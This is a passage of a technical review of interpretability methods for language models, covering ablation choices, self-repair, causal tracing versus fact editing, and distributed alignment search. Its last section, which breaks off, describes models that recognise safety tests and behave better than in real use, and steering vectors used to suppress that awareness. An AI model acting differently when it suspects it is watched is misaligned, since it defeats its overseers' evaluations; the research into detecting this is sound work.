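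Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms as well as removing information. On normal IOI prompts, the name movers direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise splits the attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers recovers the whole preference for the correct name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

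Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that results based on noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping produced the sharper peak. The methods answer different questions, since noise shows which components can restore "Paris" when the landmark is obscured, while a swap shows which can change "Rome" to "Paris". Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where a suitable pair of prompts exists, because both prompts are ordinary text.

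### One attention head in Gemma-2-2B

In May 2026, an independent researcher nearly published a finding that disappeared under a second ablation. They had trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They wanted to find the source of induction, the behaviour in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in the text predicts "B" when "A" appears again.

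The researcher wrote 2,000 artificial prompts with this pattern and looked for latents that were more active on them than on matched controls. The top latent seemed to detect the second occurrence of a recent word or phrase. The researcher then ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time and recorded the change in this latent's activation.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
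| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The researcher had partly drafted a report, based only on the zero-ablation results, saying that head 3 drives the induction latent. But replacing that head's output with its average over the prompts slightly raised the latent, and mean ablation of any head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%. The two methods did agree on head 6's effect on a second latent, which responds to parallel or repeated phrasing and fell by about 30% under both ablations.

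Mean ablation showed that the top latent doesn't need head 3's output to vary across the 2,000 prompts. The researcher considered this the test they had wanted and concluded that no single head drives the latent. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the average came from the same prompts, and every one of them contains a repeated word. If head 3 sends a similar signal whenever a word repeats, the average includes some of that signal, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Using an average over prompts without repeats would remove it.

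The experiment covers one layer of one model and one size of autoencoder, and the effect sizes come from a single run. The researcher did not try resampling, which would have been a useful third comparison. They also did not rule out backup heads or many heads each contributing a little. Earlier layers may also contribute to the latent, since their output is still in the residual stream after layer 12.

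### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2

Zero ablation also requires choosing which numbers to set to zero. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. Each attention layer in that model places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, then mixes them with a matrix called the output projection before the result enters the residual stream. The program zeroed one-twelfth of the numbers after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's contribution in place.

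Huang compared the original ablation with a corrected version that zeroes a head's output before the heads' outputs are mixed. The task was to repeat a list of four words, and the score was the log-probability of the correct last word. Across all 144 heads, the two versions' results had a correlation of 0.057, and no head ranked among the five most important in both.

The score can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 0% on a set of addition problems, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the word lists it got 99.5%, and ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. Log-probability shows changes in both cases. Probability has a similar floor. Zhang and Nanda found that, after a swap, the original answer's probability was only 0.03. It had almost no room to fall, so heads that lower it were hard to detect.

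Huang picked the top five heads on 100 examples and tested them on another 100, so that high scores due to chance in the first set would not inflate the result. On the new examples, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for sets of five random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind produced as large a drop as the chosen five.

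These results support the claim that the five heads matter more than most for this task, but not that they are specialised for it. Ablating them also hurt addition, and their extra effect on the word lists was not clearly larger than that of random heads (*p* = 0.078). This extra effect shrank in a rerun with 500 examples per task (*p* = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the same procedure found heads with a task-specific effect.

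Huang did not repeat the test with mean or resample ablation. Either might well give a different list of heads, because GPT-2's average activations are often far from zero. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and they may supply a constant that later layers depend on for almost any text.

Kousar and Zia compare mean ablation with a control edit of equal size to the same component. They take the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output, shuffle it across the output's channels, and apply the shuffled change at the same place. In the smallest of their three MambaVision classifiers, the most damaging mean ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and its shuffled version lowered it by 1.29. This result mainly shows that the network is fragile at that point, although the ablation alone would make the block look like the most important in the network. In another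 classifier, some ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their shuffled versions, so the control can also detect when a block's content matters.

### Whether a clear question settles the choice

Some researchers are not very worried by these disagreements because they think a clearly stated question determines which ablation is correct. For example, someone who wants to rebuild a behaviour from scratch should use zero, because the rebuilt version has to supply the head's constant output too. The Gemma results fit this view. Zeroing tests whether head 3's whole output supports the latent, while mean ablation tests whether its variation across the prompts does, so the two results can differ without contradicting each other.

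The question "How much worse does the model do if this head carries no information about the prompt?" is close to what people mean by relying on a head, but it doesn't specify what should replace the head's output. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify, because none of their replacement values depends on the prompt. For the median component that Li and Janson tested, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as using the optimal constant.

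Resampling can give different results depending on whether the outputs or the losses are averaged. In the classifier with two inputs, averaging the outputs over many random draws gives 50% for each label and a loss of 0.69. Averaging the losses gives infinity, because half the draws make the classifier certain of the wrong label.

A question determines which replacement value to use only if it specifies what the component would have done instead. "Does the model rely on this head?" doesn't specify this, so a researcher who asks it needs to try more than one replacement value and report which of them changed the output. The researcher could make the question more precise by asking for the smallest possible loss, which points to optimal ablation once they have also chosen a loss and a set of prompts, but this adds a condition that wasn't in the original question.

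## Necessary, sufficient and backup components

A patching result also depends on which run the researcher edits. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, such as "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". In the corrupted run, it receives one that doesn't, such as "The Louvre is in". Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, known as noising, tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer "Rome". Copying one from the clean run into the corrupted run, known as denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric, and illustrate the difference with two small circuits.

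### AND gates and OR gates

Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both components are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

| Run | A | B | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

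Noising either A or B alone breaks the AND gate but has no effect on the OR gate, because the other input is still on. Denoising either one alone restores the OR gate but not the AND gate, because the other input is still off. A researcher who only noises single components will therefore miss both inputs to the OR gate, and one who only denoises them will miss both inputs to the AND gate.

Using both directions solves the problem for these two gates, but not for every circuit. Suppose a circuit has three components and outputs 1 when at least two of them are on. Noising one leaves two on, and denoising one leaves two off. Neither changes the output, so all three components look irrelevant.

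Calling a component "sufficient" can also mislead. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's effect in the clean run. In ordinary use, the neuron still depends on the head. Denoising the head alone does not restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing.

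Papers can therefore use the same word for different estimands. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution by noising, but notes that a definition based on denoising is also valid. Each input to the OR gate contributes nothing under the noising definition but restores the whole output under the denoising one.

### Later components that make up for a loss

Trained models contain structures similar to OR gates, such as the backup heads that GPT-2 uses to identify indirect objects. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar backup behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs from 15 other prompts.

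McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, which is roughly how much the logit would fall if the layer were removed and every later layer kept its original output. The total effect is how much the logit falls when the layer is removed and the later layers run on the altered input. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large because removing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it.

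In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the top answer than before. They called this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less after an ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suggested that backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

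In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single attention heads and general text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

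In tests on up to a million tokens of text per model, self-repair appeared in many of the later heads of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens it more than made up for the head's removal, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of this self-repair doesn't involve any backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes about 14.8, so the logit falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a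 head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. It happens even for heads in the last layer of some models, where no later component could respond.

More of the repair comes from neurons that normally suppress the correct token and suppress it less after the ablation. These neurons differ between prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

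### Direct effect, compensation and total effect

The total effect is the direct effect plus any compensation, meaning the change in what later components contribute. The table shows three small networks, adapted from an example by McGrath and colleagues. In each one, A adds 3 to the output.

| Later component | Output with A | Output without A | Direct effect of removing A | Compensation | Total effect |
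|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Backup: adds 3 only when A is absent | 3 | 3 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Eraser: subtracts 3 only when A is present | 0 | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

A has the same direct effect and the same total effect in the backup and eraser networks. In the backup network, A normally produces the whole output, so a researcher who takes a total effect of zero to mean that A does nothing would be wrong. In the eraser network, A has no net influence because the eraser always cancels it, so a researcher who relies on the direct effect would wrongly conclude that A influences the output. Researchers can tell the two networks apart by measuring what the later component contributes in an unedited run, which is 0 for the backup and −3 for the eraser.

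Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. But self-repair varies across components, so a researcher may wrongly include or exclude borderline ones. Self-repair is a more serious problem for anyone who reports the size of an effect.

Erasure also seems to be common in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families, layers tended to oppose part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity of the two additions, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, averaged about −0.2. If the additions are equally long, the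 second cancels a fifth of the first.

Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the first layer's output to test whether the second layer responds to it. Doubling the output strengthened the second layer's opposition, while removing it could reverse that opposition, so that the second layer added some of what was missing. They caution that this reversal may be a separate mechanism, and that removing the output puts the model in a state it would not normally reach. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so work on that model may be a poor guide to how much later layers in newer models undo what earlier layers add.

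### Causes that single edits miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these problems to old puzzles in the philosophy of causation. In one of them, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks hit it at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one throw at a time suggests that neither mattered, because the bottle still breaks. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it has the same structure as the OR gate.

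Backup heads are closer to preemption, in which Suzy's rock hits the bottle first and Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller writes that single ablations would find the first cause and miss the backup. This is true only if the backup is incomplete, because a perfect backup would hide the first cause too. McGrath and colleagues found 70% restoration, which suggests that single ablations will usually reveal the first cause. A researcher can then ablate it and look for components that have become important.

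Overdetermination leaves no first component to start from, and testing every pair is impractical. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the largest Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token prompt, which makes more than 10¹⁸ pairs. Mueller recommends activating components that are off as well as ablating ones that are on. This would find both inputs to an OR gate but miss the two-out-of-three circuit. Mueller also acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each can be detected separately.

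Mueller's other puzzle concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The eraser network works the same way. Removing only the eraser changes the output from 0 to 3, and the eraser's activity depends on A, but removing A leaves the output at 0. Arrows from A to the eraser and from the eraser to the output therefore don't show that A affects the output.

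Near-cancellation occurs in real models. Kramár and colleagues studied a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of noising. Two of the components whose effects it underestimated most had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

Many methods for finding circuits keep only components that affect the output, so they can miss the steps that produce an intermediate result. For example, earlier researchers found a circuit that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. It included a latent in an attention layer that promotes the next number, but nothing in the circuit explained what activates it. Mueller repeated the search with the latent's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained detectors for particular numbers, which fed into detectors for lists of numbers and then detectors for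 increasing sequences.

### Where a model stores a fact

The difference between restoring a behaviour and controlling it is central to a dispute about where language models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, the form of denoising that corrupts a prompt with random noise. They obscured the subject's name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and looked for internal states of GPT-2 XL that could restore "Seattle".

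Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP modules in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

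ROME, a method developed to test this, changes the weights of one MLP layer to give the model a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test with 10,000 records, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time. Together, the two results can be read as showing that tracing finds where a fact is stored and that a successful edit there confirms the location.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the two results agree for individual facts. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME at the same layers to replace each fact with a false one. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best where the tracing effect is largest. But at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect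 and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of the explanation may be that ROME almost always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and four variants of the task. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. This left much more for the tracing effect to explain, but including it never raised the variance explained by more than 3.2 percentage points.

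One variant was to erase a fact by making the true answer less likely. This resembles unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model. Tracing was little help in choosing a layer for this variant either.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing identifies which activations can restore the original answer when noise has obscured the subject, while editing tests which weight changes can produce a new answer. An edit at one layer may override information from other layers, so it can succeed even if the edited layer had no part in recalling the original fact.

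One possible defence is Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well, which would explain why edits succeed at many layers. But if that is true, a successful edit at one layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit. The conjecture also doesn't explain why ROME scored above 96% at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, which are not middle layers, although that score covers only the prompt used for the edit, not paraphrases of it.

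Hase and colleagues credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. David Bau, who co-wrote the original paper, later studied a language model that has no attention heads in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024). He and his colleagues accept that the places tracing identifies aren't necessarily the best ones to edit, and they too found that edits worked across many early and middle layers. But location still mattered, because for two of the three kinds of weights they edited, success fell after about layer 43, which was consistent with their patching results. This agreement is between averages over many facts, so it doesn't show that tracing a particular fact reveals where to edit it.

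A later experiment on truthfulness suggests that the problem extends beyond facts and causal tracing. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a chat model, and made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed direction to each chosen head's output. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) first repeated this with random heads as a control. Editing the chosen heads worked far better (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

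Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets often worked as well as the chosen one, and about as well as fine-tuning every layer's attention output weights. The original control was misleading because its fixed directions came from the same activations used to choose the heads, so the edits suited those heads better.

The trained edits show what a head can be made to do, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a head has a special role. When Wang and Veitch trained edits for 24 random heads one at a time, 5 of them matched the fine-tuned model. If that small sample is typical, about 200 heads in the model would pass the same test. The chosen heads may still have a special role, and they did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

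## Interventions that create states the model never reaches

The trained edits in Wang and Veitch's experiment may have pushed attention heads into states that no prompt would produce. Even a simple swap can do this. In the toy model that outputs A + B, overwriting A with 4 while B stays at 1 creates a pair of values that never occurs in an unedited run.

Researchers who use an edit to explain a model's ordinary behaviour make the identification assumption that the model could have produced the edited state, or one close enough that later layers process the edited state as usual. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that researchers often don't test this assumption, although some patching experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

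### How a swap leaves the natural range

Swapping coordinates between two natural activations can create a state the model never reaches on that kind of input. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r* around a centre *c*. One activation lies at the right edge, *c* + (*r*, 0), and another at the top, *c* + (0, *r*). Combining the first coordinate of the right-edge activation with the second coordinate of the top one gives *c* + (*r*, *r*). This point is √(*r*² + *r*²) = √2·*r* from the centre, about 1.41 times the radius, so it lies outside the disc and no input in the class produces it.

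That pair is the worst case. For two points picked uniformly at random from the disc, a swap lands outside about 9% of the time. Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that swaps always stay inside a shape only if each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, and correlated activations don't fill such a box.

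Grant and colleagues then measured the shift for three methods in language models, using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance one set of points has to move to turn into another. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions, as many steering vectors do. Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap. Under all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues caution that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong, because some shifts don't matter.

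### Harmless shifts and hidden pathways

A shift is harmless to the output if the later layers compute the same result with or without it. If the next layer multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, any shift *v* in the null space of *W* is harmless, because *Wv* = 0 and so *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. If later layers use only the sign of a value, replacing it with a smaller value of the same sign also leaves the output unchanged, even if the resulting combination of values never occurs naturally.

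Whether a shift in activations is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A shift that has no effect on the output may still change activations in the layers between the intervention and the output, which would mislead a researcher studying one of those layers.

Other shifts work through what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect behaviour after an edit. In their example, a small network with three hidden units labels an input "A" if the units sum to more than zero. The two classes, A and B, each have two possible inputs. To turn a B input into an A, a researcher adds the mean difference between the classes to B's activations in the layer before these units.

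| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes the label to A both times, but for the first B input it does so entirely through unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. A researcher who checked only the label would wrongly conclude that the edit had reproduced how the network recognises A.

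As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations. In this example, the label then no longer changes to A, which they take as confirmation that the edit relied on an unnatural state. The check is less informative than that, because it also cancels the second edit, which worked through unit 1, as the first A input does. The nearest weighted average is the midpoint of the two A activations, which the network never reaches and doesn't label A. Their other suggestion, checking which units the edit has switched on, identifies the problem directly.

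An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third label, C, and a number *v* that represents the context. After the edit to the first B input, the scores for A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and *v* − 0.5. Ties go to the earlier letter, so the network answers A until *v* passes 0.75, and then C. Without the edit, it doesn't answer C until *v* passes 1.25. A researcher who tests the edit only at low values of *v* will see the expected answer and miss the change.

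### Distributed alignment search

A model may store a variable along a direction that mixes many neurons, so swapping neurons one at a time can miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for such directions. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the model might follow. For indirect object identification, the algorithm might record whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then output the other name.

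DAS rotates the activation *h* with a matrix *R*, replaces a few of the rotated coordinates with those from a second prompt's activation *h*′, and rotates the result back:

ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh + DRh′]

Here *D* keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The researcher runs the rest of the model on ĥ, makes the matching swap in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. Training adjusts *R* to make the outputs agree as often as possible, and leaves the model's weights fixed. The rate of agreement on new pairs of prompts is called interchange intervention accuracy. In the original method the researcher sets the number of coordinates, while a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

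According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score means that all the interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this agreement does not establish where the network represents each variable. The original DAS experiments found a perfect match for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal", but closer inspection showed that the representation broke down into separate representations of the words' identities.

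Researchers usually want to know whether the model uses a variable in ordinary runs, but the method measures how often swaps along the best direction found produce the predicted output. Because training selects the direction for producing that output, it can favour a route that ordinary runs never use.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how patching along a single direction can create states the model never reaches. This kind of patching changes only the part of an activation that lies along that direction. If *v* is a unit vector in the direction, and *p* and *p*′ are the projections onto *v* of the original activation *h* and the activation patched in, the result is *h* + (*p*′ − *p*)*v*.

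In their example, an input *x* produces three hidden values, (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. The input therefore affects the output only through *h*₃. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on *x* = 1 and patches in hidden values from a run on *x* = 5.

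| Patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the projections are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds 2 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching *h*₃. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit, *h*₁, and adds half of it to the dormant unit, *h*₂. Patching both units completely has no effect, because *h*₂ is 0 in both runs.

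Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP for the position of the repeated name. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in logits. A reduction of more than 100% reverses the preference.

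| Patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

All three patches worked in the residual stream. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that the layer learned to represent name position.

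Dormant pathways may also explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME could edit facts at layers where causal tracing showed little effect. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with changes along a single direction. Without the direction's disconnected part, those changes almost entirely stopped working. So an edit can add a new fact through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the old one.

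### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because even *h*₃ fails it. They calculate that, in the three-unit network, patching along what remains of *h*₃ raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

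Their calculation leaves the remaining vector at its shortened length, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full 5, contrary to a footnote in the reply, which says this would widen the gap. But the misleading direction then gives 5 as well, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values and both directions leave the same remainder. With the shortened vectors, the misleading direction does better than *h*₃, keeping 40% of its effect while *h*₃ keeps 20%. The test is therefore useless in the toy network, but this doesn't show that it fails in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

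Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction is a real finding, because patching it changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They point out that a 50% drop in logit preference can be trivial, as when a name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's starting preference was much stronger, about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% drop reduces it to roughly 6 to 1. This effect is substantial, though usually too small to change the answer.

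Their criticism of another experiment, which used facts, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in it on a single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces the second prompt's answer. The name experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names, objects and sentence templates.

Researchers still disagree about which parts of a network an explanation should refer to. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the three hidden units gives an equivalent network in which the misleading direction plays the role of *h*₃. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as simply facts about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues answer that in GPT-2 the rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, even though different components seem to do different jobs. They also consider whether the MLP contains two real signals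 that normally cancel, but they think this unlikely because the same argument would apply to almost every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

The two groups agree that this MLP does not supply the name's position. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search in layer 8, interchange accuracy was about 48% for the attention output and 4% for the MLP neurons.

### Training edits to stay near natural states

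Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything passed up through the layers at one token position has to go through it. Grant and colleagues instead change how DAS learns. For each swap, they collect natural activations from inputs where the algorithm's variables already have the values that the swap should produce. They average these into a target, *h*\*, and penalise edited activations that are far from it:

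penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of this penalty to the usual training objective brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, Grant and colleagues used the penalty alone and applied it only to the relevant directions. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes outside the training set.

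The penalty is useful where suitable natural examples exist, but the dataset for the 7-billion-parameter model contained few, so the researchers had to generate more. If two variables always change together, no natural example shows one changing alone, and the penalty has no target. The target is an average, which may itself be unnatural, like the midpoint of the two A activations. The proposed algorithm determines which examples go into the average, so a wrong algorithm gives a wrong target. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful shifts, and that they cannot reliably tell the two apart.

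### Maps flexible enough to match anything

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map. Sutter and colleagues replaced it with a reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch the space of activations before the swap. Their theorem that any algorithm can then match any network has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
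- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that a sufficiently flexible map can work out the exact input from an activation. The third means that for any output the algorithm requires, some activation will produce it. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, by matching each input to an activation that produces the required output. The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training will find it.

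An untrained network doesn't meet the last condition, so the evidence about random networks comes from experiments. In one, the task was to decide whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, and nonlinear maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a random network. Another experiment used Pythia-410M, a language model that begins to learn indirect object identification around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched the model to the proposed algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. These scores come from held-out examples, so testing on new prompts is not enough to expose the problem.

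In practice, the maps did not match every algorithm. One that begins by copying the first input stayed near 50% under every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

One response is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia-410M, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. In the equality network, linear maps scored much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones, while nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly at every layer. Linear maps can thus provide information that flexible ones lose, provided the model stores the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues,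 however, cite growing evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly.

Linearity is not a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the proposed variable. In one test, a linear map more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility.

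As with saliency maps, researchers can at least use an untrained copy of the network as a control. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map passes this test, but the eight-layer map fails because it scores about as well on the untrained model as on the trained one.

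## Steering a model to learn how it acts when it does not suspect a test

Developers often test a language model by placing it in a staged situation where it could do harm, such as a simulated company whose records it could secretly delete. If the model recognises the test, it may behave better than it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is the model's representation or belief that it is being tested. To find out how the model would act without this awareness, developers build a steering vector that represents testing, subtract it from the model's activations, and rerun the test. The target question is how the model would act if it believed it was in real use, but the estimand is how it acts on the test with the vector subtracted at a chosen strength.

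### Building a vector

The usual method compares pairs of prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs with wording such as "You are talking to a real user" in one prompt and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in the other. The vector for a layer is the average difference in activations:

v = (1/n) × Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

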